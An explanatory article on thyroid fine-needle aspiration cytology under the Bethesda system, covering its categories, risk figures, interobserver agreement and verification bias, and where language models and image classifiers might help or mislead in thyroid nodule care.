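# Language models in thyroid cytology under the Bethesda system: where they could help and where they could mislead

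## What does a Bethesda category say, and what happens next?

The Bethesda System for Reporting Thyroid Cytopathology has six categories for reporting on cells from a lump in the thyroid, the hormone-producing gland at the front of the neck. A doctor collects the cells through a thin needle, in a procedure called fine-needle aspiration (FNA). A cytopathologist, a doctor who diagnoses disease from loose cells, then examines them under a microscope and picks a category. Each category has a name, an estimated risk of cancer and a usual next step, ranging from a routine scan to removal of the gland. The system grew out of a conference that the US National Cancer Institute held in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2007. The three editions of its handbook appeared in 2010, 2017 and 2023.

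Language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could be used at several points in this process. Some accept images, so a laboratory could show them pictures of the cells. Any of them can process a written report and suggest what to do next. Whether either use would help a patient depends on what a category is for and how much can be determined from the cells. Most samples are fairly easy to categorize. Two categories, atypia of undetermined significance (AUS) and follicular neoplasm, exist for samples that are harder to categorize, and doctors often call these two categories "indeterminate".

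### From a lump to a needle

Thyroid nodules are extremely common and mostly harmless. *Evaluation and Management of Thyroid Nodules*, a British consensus statement (Moorthy, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026), estimates that up to 68% of people have a detectable nodule. Fewer than 10% of nodules are malignant, and most of those are tiny cancers that rarely shorten a person's life. Doctors therefore test nodules in large part to identify the people they can safely leave untreated.

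An invented patient, a woman of 52, has a CT scan of her neck for an unrelated reason, and it shows a thyroid nodule 2.2 cm across. Moorthy and colleagues suggest considering an ultrasound scan for nodules found by chance if they measure at least 1.5 cm in people aged 35 or over, or at least 1 cm in younger adults, so she qualifies. Nodules that take up the tracer on a PET scan go to ultrasound at any size, because up to 30.8% of them prove malignant.

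Before the scan, her doctor measures thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH) in her blood and finds a normal level. A low level can mean that the nodule is making thyroid hormone on its own. Such "hot" nodules are rarely cancer, but under the microscope their cells are numerous and arranged much like those of a follicular tumour, so the British group advises against sampling them routinely. A person or machine reading the slide without the TSH result lacks a fact that could change the answer.

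The sonographer then scores the nodule on a standard scale. On the British scale, U2 means benign, U3 indeterminate, U4 suspicious and U5 malignant. American and European scales consider both appearance and size, and usually recommend FNA above a threshold between 1 and 2.5 cm, which is lower for more suspicious-looking nodules. Our patient's nodule scores U3 and measures more than 2 cm, which is enough for FNA. If it had measured 1.5 cm, her clinic could have chosen to scan her again later instead.

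The operator watches the needle on the ultrasound screen, draws up some material and spreads it on glass slides. The laboratory then stains the slides, commonly using both Papanicolaou and Diff-Quik. The Papanicolaou stain is used on slides fixed in alcohol and shows the nuclei in detail, while Diff-Quik is a fast stain for air-dried slides. In *Bethesda System for Reporting Thyroid Cytopathology*, Han and Fan describe how colloid, the protein gel that the thyroid stores, turns green or orange-pink with Papanicolaou and blue-violet with Diff-Quik. Cytopathologists know both stains, but the difference could matter a good deal to a model whose training images came mostly from one of them.

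### Are there enough cells?

The first step in assessing a thyroid sample is to check whether it contains enough cells. *Nondiagnostic* (Crothers, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) gives the third edition's minimum as six groups of well-preserved, clearly visible follicular cells (the cells that make thyroid hormone), with at least ten cells in each group, preferably on one slide. A sample that falls short goes into the first category, nondiagnostic.

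*Thyroid Cytology* (Schaberg, 2023), a set of teaching notes, lists three exceptions. The count doesn't matter if there is any atypia (cells that look abnormal), if a solid nodule has abundant inflammation, or if there is abundant colloid and the imaging also fits a harmless colloid nodule. Atypia is an exception because the rule is meant to prevent calling a nodule benign on too little evidence, but even a few abnormal cells are reason for concern. A program that rejected every sample with fewer than six groups would throw away some of the samples that most need a second look.

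The number six has no strong justification, and Crothers and colleagues concede that there is no consensus on how many cells are enough. The classification of cyst fluid is also partly a matter of convention. Under Bethesda, a sample of fluid and scavenger cells with no follicular cells is nondiagnostic, but Ribeiro, Canberk and Bongiovanni (2026) write in *The Role of Cytology, Histology and Molecular Pathology in the Diagnostic Process* that doctors can manage it as benign when neither the ultrasound nor the patient's history raises suspicion. Suzuki and Bychkov (2025) point out in *Bethesda system diagnostic categories* that some laboratories in Japan report the same fluid as an adequate sample because its cancer risk is about the same as that of a benign result.

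A nondiagnostic sample usually leads to a repeat needle aspiration. The third edition of the Bethesda system no longer advises waiting three months for the repeat, because an early one gives usable material in up to 80% of cases, according to Manucha, Sharma and Tabbara's 2024 summary for the College of American Pathologists. British clinics aim for at least 85% of samples to be adequate, and Suzuki and Bychkov treat a nondiagnostic rate above 20% as a sign of a problem with the sampling or the laboratory.

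### The six categories

If the slide has enough cells, the cytopathologist examines their arrangement and nuclei. Healthy follicular cells lie in flat sheets, evenly spaced like a honeycomb, with round nuclei about the size of a red blood cell or slightly larger. Papillary carcinoma, the most common thyroid cancer, is visible mainly in the nuclei, which become large, pale, grooved and irregular in outline, sometimes with a pocket of cytoplasm pushed into them (a pseudoinclusion). The main clue to a follicular tumour is the arrangement of its cells, which crowd into small rings called microfollicles. Han and Fan cite a proposal to reserve that word for crowded, flat groups of fewer than 15 cells in a circle at least two-thirds complete. A sample can also consist largely of oncocytes, which are follicular cells swollen with granular cytoplasm.

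The risks and management in the table below come from *Overview of Diagnostic Terminology and Reporting* (Baloch, Cooper and colleagues, 2023), the opening chapter of the third edition. The cell descriptions are condensed from Han and Fan and from Ribeiro and colleagues. Risk of malignancy (ROM) here means the share of surgically removed nodules in a category that proved to be cancer. A lobectomy removes one half of the thyroid, and molecular testing looks for genetic changes in the sampled cells.

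| Category | Cells seen | Mean ROM, operated nodules (range) | Mean ROM without NIFTP | Usual management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I. Nondiagnostic | Too few follicular cells, cells hidden by blood or clot, or cyst fluid only | 13% (5–20%) | 12% | Repeat FNA with ultrasound guidance |
| II. Benign | Flat, even sheets with colloid; in thyroiditis, lymphocytes among follicular cells | 4% (2–7%) | 2% | Clinical and ultrasound follow-up |
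| III. AUS | Mild or patchy nuclear changes, or a sparse sample made up of microfollicles or oncocytes | 22% (13–30%) | 16% | Repeat FNA, molecular testing, diagnostic lobectomy or surveillance |
| IV. Follicular neoplasm | Many cells, mostly in microfollicles, ribbons or crowded clumps, or almost all oncocytes | 30% (23–34%) | 23% | Molecular testing, diagnostic lobectomy |
| V. Suspicious for malignancy | Features of cancer, usually papillary, but too few or incomplete | 74% (67–83%) | 65% | Molecular testing, lobectomy or near-total thyroidectomy |
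| VI. Malignant | Clear features of a specific cancer | 97% (97–100%) | 94% | Lobectomy or near-total thyroidectomy |

These risks are overestimates for the lower categories, because surgeons mostly operate on nodules that also worry them for some other reason. For benign results, Baloch and colleagues put the true overall risk at 1 to 2%, compared with 4% among nodules that were operated on. In children, the average risks are higher, at 28% for AUS and 50% for follicular neoplasm.

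The steps between categories are uneven. From AUS to follicular neoplasm, the mean risk rises by eight percentage points and the management options overlap. From follicular neoplasm to suspicious, it rises by 44 points and removal of nearly the whole gland becomes an option. An error of one category may therefore change the patient's care very little or substantially, depending on the categories involved. How often each error could occur depends partly on how common the categories are. According to Suzuki and Bychkov, 60 to 70% of samples are classified as benign, 7% as follicular neoplasm, 3% as suspicious and 5% as malignant. Their range for AUS is 1 to 20%, which reflects laboratories' habits as well as differences between patients.

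If our patient's result is AUS, her report opens with the category name and then the subtype, and the cytopathologist may add a comment. Many laboratories keep standard wording for these comments. At the UC Davis medical centre in Sacramento, California, pathologists use short codes to insert ready-made text. The text for cyst fluid recommends comparing the result with the imaging and considering a repeat sample of any solid part. Much of the advice the referring doctor receives is in these comments rather than in the category.

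Her doctors can choose any of the four options in the table. Ribeiro and colleagues recommend at least one repeat FNA before anything more expensive. Most AUS nodules turn out benign on the second sample, which tends to have more cells in better condition. If the second result is also AUS, the risk may rise to about 30%, the same as for follicular neoplasm, and molecular testing or a lobectomy becomes easier to justify. If she has the operation, a pathologist will examine the whole nodule for invasion of its capsule or of blood vessels, which an aspirate cannot show. Most studies of diagnostic accuracy also use that result, the histology, as the reference standard for judging whether a reading is right or wrong.

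### What the 2023 edition changed

The most visible change was to the names. Until 2023, laboratories could choose between two names for three of the categories: "nondiagnostic" or "unsatisfactory", AUS or "follicular lesion of undetermined significance" (FLUS), and "follicular neoplasm" or "suspicious for a follicular neoplasm". The editors kept the first name of each pair. Song (2024) explains in *Highlights of the 2023 Bethesda System for Reporting Thyroid Cytopathology, 3rd Edition* that FLUS was too narrow because it covered only lesions of follicular cells, whereas some worrying samples come from the parathyroid glands, a lymphoma or medullary cancer, which starts in a different type of thyroid cell. The editors dropped "suspicious for a follicular neoplasm" because it was too easy to confuse with "suspicious for malignancy", a category with more than twice the risk. They prefer names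 to numerals in reports for similar reasons.

The editors also divided AUS in two. "AUS with nuclear atypia" covers cases whose nuclei suggest papillary carcinoma, and "AUS-other" covers the rest, such as those with sparse microfollicles or oncocytes. Cochand-Priollet and Maleki (2023), in *Cytology and Histology of Thyroid Nodules*, give a risk of 36 to 44% for the first group and 15 to 23% for the second, but say the figures still need precise assessment. The groups may also be very unequal in size. Manucha and colleagues cite a study in which only 15% of AUS cases had nuclear atypia, and its researchers wondered whether AUS-other would become the new wastebasket category. If those proportions are typical, the 22% usually quoted for AUS mostly describes AUS-other. A patient with nuclear atypia who looks up "AUS" and finds 22% is seeing a figure about half as high as her own risk.

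Noninvasive follicular thyroid neoplasm with papillary-like nuclear features (NIFTP) is a tumour that has a complete capsule, grows in follicles, has nuclei resembling those of papillary carcinoma and does not invade. Until 2016, pathologists classed it as a variant of papillary carcinoma, and doctors treated it as cancer. An international panel then reviewed patients' outcomes, found a very low risk of harm and removed "carcinoma" from the name. Because the diagnosis requires ruling out invasion, pathologists cannot make it from an aspirate. Before surgery, cytopathologists mostly place these tumours in AUS, follicular neoplasm or suspicious for malignancy. Han and Fan write that cytopathologists who suspect NIFTP should choose follicular neoplasm over the two higher categories, to spare the patient an aggressive operation.

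The third edition therefore gives the risk of malignancy with and without NIFTP counted as cancer. Excluding NIFTP lowers the risk by 6.4 percentage points for AUS, 7.1 for follicular neoplasm and 9.1 for suspicious for malignancy. Anyone who tests a model against histology has to make the same choice. Flagging a NIFTP is correct if NIFTP counts as cancer and a false positive if it doesn't, so two studies could report different accuracy for the same answers on the same slides.

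The risk figures have changed along with the category names. In Song's comparison of the editions, the risk for AUS was about 5 to 15% in 2010, 10 to 30% in 2017, and 22% with a range of 13 to 30% in the third edition. The UC Davis template for benign results still pairs the third edition's term "follicular nodular disease" with a risk of 0 to 3%, the range from the first two editions. Han and Fan's review of the third edition gives the AUS range as 12–30% in its table and 13–30% in its text. A language model's training data very probably contain all of these versions, so its answer about AUS may look correct but come from an edition that the laboratory no longer uses.

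### Sensitivity, specificity and kappa

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that a test flags. Suppose surgeons remove 20 nodules that prove to be cancer. Before surgery, a cytopathologist had called 10 of them suspicious or malignant, 8 AUS or follicular neoplasm, and 2 benign. The sensitivity is 50% (10 of 20) if only suspicious and malignant results count as flagged, and 90% (18 of 20) if AUS and follicular neoplasm count too.

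Specificity is the share of non-cancers that a test clears. Suppose the surgeons also removed 30 harmless nodules, of which the cytopathologist had called 24 benign, 5 AUS or follicular neoplasm, and 1 suspicious. With the line drawn at AUS, the specificity is 24 out of 30, or 80%. With the line at suspicious, the same readings give 29 out of 30, or 97%. An investigator could also drop the indeterminate cases and report a respectable-looking sensitivity of 83% and specificity of 96%, but those figures would leave out 13 of the 50 patients. So a percentage for a six-category system means little unless one knows where the investigators drew the line and what they did with AUS.

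Ribeiro and colleagues quote a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 96% for ultrasound-guided FNA in practice. Judging by their review's reference list, the figures seem to come from a meta-analysis of large nodules, so they may not hold for the smaller ones clinics see every day.

The risk of malignancy (ROM) is the share of nodules in a category that are cancer, whereas sensitivity is the share of cancers that the test catches. ROM therefore shifts with the mix of patients. A referral hospital and a local clinic can read slides equally well and still have different ROMs for atypia of undetermined significance (AUS).

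Kappa measures how much two readers agree beyond what chance would produce. Suppose two cytopathologists sort 100 slides into benign and AUS, each calls 80 of them benign, and they agree on 80 slides. If they had assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would still be expected to agree on 68 slides (64 benign, 4 AUS). They gained 12 slides over chance out of a possible 32, which gives a kappa of 12/32, or about 0.38. Perfect agreement would be 1 and chance level 0. Plain kappa counts every disagreement equally, so benign against malignant counts the same as AUS against follicular neoplasm. Weighted kappa penalizes wider gaps more and is usually the fairer measure for Bethesda categories. Kappa matters here because cytopathologists disagree most about the indeterminate categories, and a model can hardly agree with them better than they agree with one another.

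### Where a model could be placed

An image classifier and a language model work differently, even when given the same slide. Developers train a classifier on images that people have labelled until its output matches the labels. It then turns each new image into a probability for each category, or simply for cancer. The possible answers are fixed in advance, and the developers can move the threshold to trade sensitivity against specificity. A language model generates text piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of what came before, and a multimodal one does this with an image as part of the input. It can take the patient's age, TSH, ultrasound score and a photograph of the cells in one request, and reply in prose. However, the reply may change with the wording of the request, and a figure such as "about 70% likely" is generated text like the rest. Both kinds of probability need calibration,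 a check of stated risks against actual outcomes, before a doctor can use them as risks.

A whole-slide image, the high-resolution scan of an entire glass slide, can contain billions of pixels. Developers of classifiers typically cut it into thousands of small tiles and process them all. With a general-purpose chatbot, a person usually searches the slide first and uploads a few good fields.

Developers could also combine a classifier that analyzes the slide with a language model that writes up the result. The table lists the steps in a patient's care in order and shows where each type of model might be used.

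| Point in the path | Image classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Referral and ultrasound | Score the nodule on the scan | Collect TSH, history and earlier results from the record |
| At the needle | Count cell groups on a quick stain, so that the operator can sample again at once | Little to add |
| Reading the slide | Point out abnormal fields; propose a category | Describe selected images and propose a category, taking the history into account |
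| Writing the report | Supply a probability | Draft the comment; check the category against the description and the current terminology |
| Deciding what to do | Little to add | Set out the options for the doctor; explain the result to the patient |
| After surgery | Gain new labelled slides for training | Match cytology reports with histology reports |

Classifiers used at the reading stage have the most evidence behind them. Ribeiro and colleagues mention sensitivities and specificities above 90% for such systems, including for recognizing papillary carcinoma, which trained humans can also identify by its nuclei. This is only mildly encouraging for our patient with AUS, because her sample was placed in that category for having features that were faint or few.

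The task in the last row of the table is the most routine and carries little immediate danger, because no patient is waiting for the answer. The *2023 European Thyroid Association Clinical Practice Guidelines for thyroid nodule management* recommend that each centre work out its own risk of malignancy for every category. Someone has to find each patient's cytology report, find the surgical report if there was an operation, check that both concern the same nodule, and decide how to count the NIFTPs.

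## Why are AUS and follicular neoplasm so hard to settle?

When a hospital compares its cytology reports with its surgical results, it finds a mixture of harmless nodules, low-risk tumours and cancers in both AUS and follicular neoplasm. The cytopathologist may have been unable to tell them apart before surgery because loose cells do not show the feature that defines the cancer. The needle may also have missed the relevant cells or collected too few. Even when the relevant cells are on the slide, another cytopathologist may put it in a different category. These problems can all affect the same nodule, but they have different remedies, and reading the slide more carefully helps with only some of them.

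### What loose cells cannot show

A follicular adenoma is benign and a follicular carcinoma is cancer, yet both are lumps of follicular cells crowded into microfollicles, usually inside a capsule. Only the carcinoma has grown through its capsule or into a blood vessel, and a pathologist can't check for this until after surgery. The needle draws cells out of the nodule and smearing scatters them over the slide, so nobody can tell where they lay in relation to the capsule.

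Rossi, Piermattei and colleagues (2025), in *Thyroid cytology*, call the distinction impossible on FNA. They say the same of telling oncocytic adenoma from oncocytic carcinoma, and NIFTP from the invasive tumour that most resembles it. Dividing cells, dead tissue and very irregular nuclei point towards cancer, and some researchers have linked a panel of protein stains to malignancy, but none of these findings shows whether the tumour has invaded its capsule.

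A result of follicular neoplasm also does not confirm that there is a follicular tumour. The third edition recommends including a warning in such reports, quoted by Manucha and colleagues, that about 30% of these nodules turn out after removal to be benign follicular nodular disease. This is a common, harmless overgrowth of thyroid tissue.

Cytopathologists often place follicular carcinomas in categories other than follicular neoplasm. Słowińska-Klencka, Popowicz and colleagues (2025), in *Thyroid Nodules with Nuclear Atypia of Undetermined Significance (AUS-Nuclear)*, reviewed 18,225 nodules sampled at one hospital in Łódź, Poland, between 2018 and 2023. The nodules that surgeons removed included 23 follicular carcinomas. Before surgery, cytopathologists had classified 13 of these as AUS, 5 as benign, 4 as suspicious for malignancy and 1 as follicular neoplasm. Local practice explains part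 of this. Polish guidance reserves "follicular neoplasm" for cases in which the pathologist expects an operation, and the hospital used the category for just 0.2% of nodules.

Some of the missing information is found outside the slide. A parathyroid adenoma inside the thyroid can shed cells in microfollicles and be mistaken for a follicular neoplasm. Rossi and colleagues advise suspecting one when the ultrasound shows a nodule at the back of the gland and the cells have small dark nuclei, little cytoplasm and no colloid around them. A stain for parathyroid hormone can confirm it. A person or a model with only a photograph of the cells lacks the ultrasound and the stain result.

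### When the needle misses

Lei, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical application of TBSRTC in thyroid FNAC*, compared needle results with surgical histology at a cancer hospital in Shenzhen, China. They excluded AUS and follicular neoplasm, and counted nondiagnostic and benign results as negative and suspicious and malignant results as positive. Of 1,068 results, 54 disagreed with the histology (41 missed cancers or low-risk tumours and 13 false positives). Two senior pathologists reviewed the slides and attributed 39 of the 54 to sampling and 15 to interpretation.

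In 28 of the 41 misses, the tumour measured 3 mm or less. Nine of those tumours lay inside a larger benign nodule, where the needle had entered the right nodule but collected only benign cells, so no reader could have found cancer on the slides. By contrast, nine of the 13 false alarms came from misinterpreting cells that the needle had collected properly.

The 39-to-15 split doesn't cover the indeterminate categories, because Lei and colleagues left them out of the count. For AUS, repeat samples are better evidence. *Atypia of Undetermined Significance in Thyroid Fine Needle Aspiration Cytology Revisited*, by Fernández-Aceñero, Merino and colleagues, describes 251 patients with AUS at a Madrid hospital, of whom 186 had a second FNA. The second result was benign in 45%, AUS again in 20%, a higher category in 25% and inadequate in 10%. Patients whose category went up had had fewer needle passes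 the first time (an average of 1.8, against 2.3 for the others), which suggests that some of the first samples contained too little material. But a second sample also brings a second reading, so some of those results might have changed if a colleague had looked at the first slide again.

Manucha and colleagues write that samples with few cells, drying artefacts, blood or clot should be classed as nondiagnostic or benign rather than AUS, unless there is genuine atypia. Cytopathologists do not always do this. When the Madrid group reviewed the slides of their operated patients, neither nuclear nor architectural atypia was the main reason for the AUS label in 12% of cases. The cytopathologists had instead relied on scarce material, a few oncocytes with no other cells, or a lack of colloid.

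### Harmless cells that look dangerous

Even a good sample can fall close to the boundary between AUS and follicular neoplasm. *A Comprehensive Approach to the Thyroid Bethesda Category III (AUS)* (Bagıs, Can and colleagues, 2024) sets out the third edition's criteria, several of which depend on proportions. A well-filled sample is AUS if 50 to 70% of its follicular cells lie in microfollicles or crowded groups, and follicular neoplasm if 70% or more do. Cytopathologists normally judge these proportions by eye, so two careful people could estimate 65% and 75% for the same slide, which could lead to different care for the patient.

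The table lists four common sources of confusion, drawn from Rossi and colleagues and from Bagıs and colleagues.

| Finding | What it can resemble | What helps to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Thyroiditis | Papillary carcinoma, because inflamed follicular cells can have large, pale, grooved nuclei; lymphoma, if lymphocytes dominate | A mixed population of lymphocytes among the follicular cells; flow cytometry (a test that sorts cells by their surface proteins) if lymphoma is a concern |
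| Oncocytic change | An oncocytic tumour | Known thyroiditis or a gland with many nodules |
| Cyst-lining cells under repair | Papillary carcinoma | Sharp cell borders, dense cytoplasm and smooth nuclear outlines |
| Sparse microfollicles | A follicular tumour | A second sample with more cells |

Thyroiditis accounted for three of the 13 false alarms in Shenzhen, and overgrowth of normal follicular cells for another four. Radioiodine treatment for Graves' disease, an autoimmune cause of an overactive thyroid, can also cause false alarms because it can leave follicular cells with large, dark, uneven nuclei. Rossi and colleagues consider the patient's history crucial for avoiding a false diagnosis of cancer in these cases.

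With oncocytes, the patient's history can decide the category. Under the third edition, a sample with many cells, nearly all of them oncocytes, normally counts as an oncocytic follicular neoplasm. If the patient has thyroiditis or a multinodular gland, the cytopathologist may call the same slide AUS instead. Bagıs and colleagues had nine such AUS nodules in their series from Trakya University in Edirne, Turkey, and none was cancer. Six were inflammation or another non-neoplastic change rather than tumours or ordinary benign nodules. Nine is a small number, but the result supports the exception. Because the exception depends on the history, a model needs the clinical details to apply the rule.

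Atypical cyst-lining cells pose a different problem because papers disagree on their AUS subcategory. Cyst-lining cells repair the wall of a cyst and can have enlarged, sometimes grooved nuclei. Bagıs and colleagues list atypical ones under AUS with nuclear atypia, whereas Rossi and colleagues recommend AUS-other, and both cite the third edition. A language model that has learned from both papers could give either answer and cite a respectable source for it. Rossi and colleagues add that a few mildly atypical cyst-lining cells among benign follicular cells don't need an AUS label.

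Sparse microfollicles are hard to interpret because a needle that picks up a small clump from a harmless nodule can produce the same slide as one that barely touches a follicular tumour. Of 28 operated nodules in Edirne with few cells and widespread architectural atypia, five (18%) were cancer.

### Why nuclear atypia carries about twice the risk

Manucha and colleagues put the risk of malignancy for AUS with nuclear atypia at roughly twice that of other AUS. The Łódź figures show a similar gap among operated nodules. If NIFTP and similar low-risk tumours are counted as cancer, 28.9% of nodules with nuclear atypia were cancer, compared with 12.2% of the others. If these tumours are not counted as cancer, the figures are 23.7% and 10.3%. Bagıs and colleagues left low-risk tumours out and found a threefold gap among their 260 operated nodules, 42.0% with nuclear atypia against 13.9% without.

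The types of cancer help explain the gap. In Łódź, papillary carcinoma made up 62% of the cancers in the group with nuclear atypia and 30% of those in AUS-other, while follicular carcinoma made up 8% and 30%, respectively. Abnormal nuclei are a direct, if incomplete, sign of papillary carcinoma. Microfollicles are just as typical of adenomas as of carcinomas, so an AUS result based on them is weaker evidence of cancer.

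The doubled risk is an average across very different slides. In Edirne, 15 of the 23 nodules (65%) with marked nuclear changes in only part of the sample, or in a sparse sample, were cancer, which is close to the usual range for "suspicious for malignancy". In Łódź, nodules with both nuclear and architectural atypia had a lower risk (13%) than those with nuclear atypia alone (35%). The difference in Edirne was in the same direction but small enough to be due to chance, and Słowińska-Klencka and colleagues cite a study of children that found the opposite.

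Ultrasound class affected cancer risk more than AUS subgroup did. Among operated AUS nodules in Łódź that fell into the most suspicious ultrasound class, 78% of those with nuclear atypia and 41% of AUS-other nodules were cancer. In the low-risk class, the rates were 13% and 6.5%. An AUS-other nodule in the most suspicious class was therefore about three times as likely to be cancer as a nodule with nuclear atypia in the low-risk class. The most suspicious class contained only 50 AUS nodules, so its percentages are imprecise, but a reader who sees only the slide lacks much of the evidence.

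### How well do cytopathologists agree?

The best-known study of the question is by Cibas and colleagues (2013). Hershman, in *Cytopathologic Diagnosis of Thyroid Nodules Varies Considerably*, describes how they collected samples from 14 academic centres and 35 community practices in a trial of a genetic test, and compared the local diagnoses with those of a panel of three experts. In the main analysis of 336 nodules, local and expert diagnoses agreed in 74% of cases when grouped as benign, indeterminate, malignant or inadequate, with "suspicious" counted as indeterminate. With all six Bethesda categories, agreement fell to 64%. The local pathologists also used the indeterminate categories more often than the experts did.

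The experts unknowingly read the same slides again more than a month later. Depending on the expert, 60 to 83% of the second diagnoses matched the first. So a considerable part of the disagreement between two experts comes from each expert's own inconsistency.

These figures may be somewhat too pessimistic. Hershman notes that most sites did not yet report in Bethesda categories (57% of the academic centres and 91% of the community practices), so the experts had to translate the sites' written reports. About three quarters of the slides were only air-dried, which makes nuclear detail harder to judge. Veracyte, the company behind the genetic test, paid for the study and stood to gain from doubts about diagnosis by microscope. Still, neither the translation nor the funding explains why the experts changed their minds.

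Other studies report much better agreement. In *Interobserver variability in diagnosing thyroid fine-needle aspiration cytology* (2024), three trained pathologists independently reclassified slides from 156 patients under the 2023 Bethesda system. Kappa for the three pairs of readers was 0.74, 0.84 and 0.84. The pathologists all used the same slides and the same edition, with no old reports to translate. They also read two years of archived samples rather than a selection of difficult ones.

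How often cytopathologists agree can depend heavily on which cases they review. Suppose two cytopathologists agree on 95% of easy slides and 50% of hard ones. They would agree on about 90% of a set with 90 easy and 10 hard slides, but only 59% of a set with 20 easy and 80 hard slides. Hershman cites real studies with both high and low agreement. A second opinion on 922 thyroid samples found disagreement in 13%, including 44 cases where it was serious enough to affect treatment, but among 129 patients with indeterminate results, cytopathologists agreed in only 37%.

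In *Interobserver variability in inconclusive diagnostic categories of thyroid fine needle aspiration cytology* (2023), pathologists in Thailand reread 72 samples that a colleague had called AUS or FLUS. About 72% changed category, including 46% that became benign and 12.5% that became carcinoma. The reported kappas are high, between 0.67 and 0.90, but they measure how well each reader agreed with the group's consensus, and readers tend to agree with a consensus they helped to form. Only the reclassification figures show how likely a patient's AUS result is to change when the sample is reread.

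The type of tumour also affects how hard a sample is to classify. Gokozan, Mostyka and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic interobserver agreement for thyroid fine-needle aspirates*, gave 24 samples with known genetic changes to seven reviewers, including trainees and specialists. Five were AUS samples with BRAF V600E, a mutation typical of papillary carcinoma, and the reviewers' most common answer was AUS in four of them. Eleven had genetic changes resembling RAS mutations, which are common in tumours with a follicular pattern, and the most common answer differed from the original diagnosis in six of them. The contrast between the two groups is roughly what one would expect, because BRAF mutations tend to produce conspicuous nuclear changes and RAS mutations subtler ones. More experienced cytopathologists agreed with each other more often.

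Anyone who tests a model against cytopathologists' categories should therefore have at least two cytopathologists read the same slides. A kappa of 0.5 between model and human would be poor on the archive slides but quite good on indeterminate ones.

### How much AUS is too much?

Because it is easy to put doubtful cases in AUS, the Bethesda system recommends a limit on its use. Papers give this limit as 7%, 10% or "7–10%" of all thyroid samples because the recommendation changed. *Rate of malignancy for thyroid nodules with AUS/FLUS cytopathology* lists a maximum of 7% for the 2009 version and 10% for the 2017 edition, and Gokturk Ozcan, Gagnon and colleagues confirm that the 2023 edition kept the 10% limit. Papers that give "7–10%", such as the one by Ribeiro and colleagues, combine the old limit with the current one.

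Laboratories' AUS rates vary far more widely than that. *Performance of Two‐Tiered Subclassification of Atypia of Undetermined Significance* gives published rates from 1% to 22.6%. The laboratory in that paper had a rate of 3.8%, which its staff attribute to strict thresholds, but it also called 15.8% of its samples nondiagnostic. A laboratory can easily meet the ceiling by putting doubtful samples in another category. Edirne's rate of 17.6% was well above the ceiling.

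The third edition also suggests that a laboratory should have no more than three AUS results for every malignant one. This ratio is meant to allow for differences between patients, since a hospital that sees more cancer will also see more borderline cases, but it doesn't always work. Łódź had an AUS rate of 10.3%, almost exactly at the ceiling, but it had 1,874 AUS results and only 95 malignant ones, a ratio of nearly 20. Shenzhen had 150 AUS results and 1,075 malignant ones, a ratio of 0.14. These ratios mostly reflect which patients each hospital sees, since Łódź is an endocrine centre that samples many benign nodules and Shenzhen is a cancer hospital.

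A more informative check combines the AUS rate with molecular test results. *Atypia of undetermined significance and ThyroSeq v3-positive call rates* (2024) reports the AUS rate and the share of positive molecular tests for each cytopathologist at one laboratory. A cytopathologist with a high AUS rate and a low share of positive tests is probably classifying benign nodules as AUS. The same check would work for a model, whose developers could otherwise set its AUS rate to any figure.

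### Cancer among how many nodules?

Suppose a clinic has 100 AUS nodules. Surgeons remove 50 of them, and 15 prove to be cancer, so the risk of malignancy among the removed nodules is 30%. Among all 100, the risk could be as low as 15% if none of the other 50 is cancer, or 30% if the other 50 have the same risk as those removed. The true figure is probably in between, because surgeons tend to remove the more worrying nodules.

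This distortion is called verification bias, because only some results are checked. The size of the gap depends on how selective the surgeons are. The table shows AUS results from three hospitals and does not count low-risk tumours such as NIFTP as cancer. The Kosovo figures come from *Thyroid cytology Bethesda category III (AUS/FLUS)* (Limani, Limani and colleagues, 2026).

| Hospital | AUS results | Operated | Cancers | Cancers among operated | Known cancers among all |
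|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Łódź (Słowińska-Klencka and colleagues) | 1,874 | 406 | 60 | 14.8% | 3.2% |
| Kosovo (Limani and colleagues) | 243 | 186 | 57 | 30.6% | 23.5% |
| Shenzhen (Lei and colleagues) | 150 | 42 | 26 | 61.9% | 17.3% |

Among operated AUS nodules, the cancer rate in Shenzhen is twice that in Kosovo, but known cancers make up a smaller share of all AUS nodules in Shenzhen. Surgeons removed 28% of AUS nodules in Shenzhen and 77% in Kosovo. The gap between the operated and overall rates is even wider in a South Korean series listed in *Rate of malignancy for thyroid nodules with AUS/FLUS cytopathology*, where the same 70 cancers were 73% of operated nodules and 10% of all nodules.

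Kosovo also has a third figure, 41.9%, which is the risk among the 136 of 186 operated nodules for which Limani and colleagues could match the needle sample to a particular surgical result. The lower figure of 30.6% assumes that none of the other 50 was cancer. Repeat samples also affect the estimates. In their main analysis, the Łódź group counted a nodule that was AUS the first time and malignant the second as malignant, not AUS. When they counted every nodule that had ever been AUS, the risk among operated nodules with nuclear atypia rose from 28.9% to 35.1%, with low-risk tumours included. The higher figure is the relevant one for a patient who has just had her first AUS result.

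Verification bias also affects a model's measured accuracy. In the example of 100 nodules, suppose a model clears 14 of the 35 harmless nodules that surgeons removed, giving it a specificity of 40%. If the 50 unoperated nodules are all harmless, and most look harmless, suppose the model would clear 45 of them. Its specificity among all harmless nodules would then be 59 out of 85, or 69%, but a study based on surgical results would report only the 40%.

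Something similar has happened to human readers. *Evolution of thyroid fine-needle aspiration biopsy performance over 15 years* covers a single centre where the same two pathologists read every sample from 2009 to 2023. With AUS and higher categories counted as positive, specificity fell from 58% in the years up to 2014 to 33% afterwards, while sensitivity rose from 86% to 95%. The researchers attribute this to a change in why patients had surgery, as operations for an overactive thyroid became rare and AUS became a common reason to operate. The share of removed nodules that were cancer rose from 22% to 50%. In the later period, an AUS result was about a third as common among the cancers as among the benign nodules, mainly because many benign nodules with AUS results were removed. The categories' overall ability to rank nodules by risk hardly changed.

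### Pathologists disagree about histology too

Histology is the best reference standard available, but it is least reliable for the tumours that matter most here. Harahap, Mutmainnah and colleagues, in *Diagnostic challenges in the assessment of thyroid neoplasms using nuclear features*, showed 15 Indonesian pathologists the same 14 digital slides of thyroid tumours. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.27 for invasion of the capsule, 0.35 for invasion of blood vessels, and 0.17 for the three-point nuclear score that pathologists use in diagnosing NIFTP. After two online training sessions, agreement on the nuclear score rose to 0.39, though the improvement narrowly missed statistical significance.

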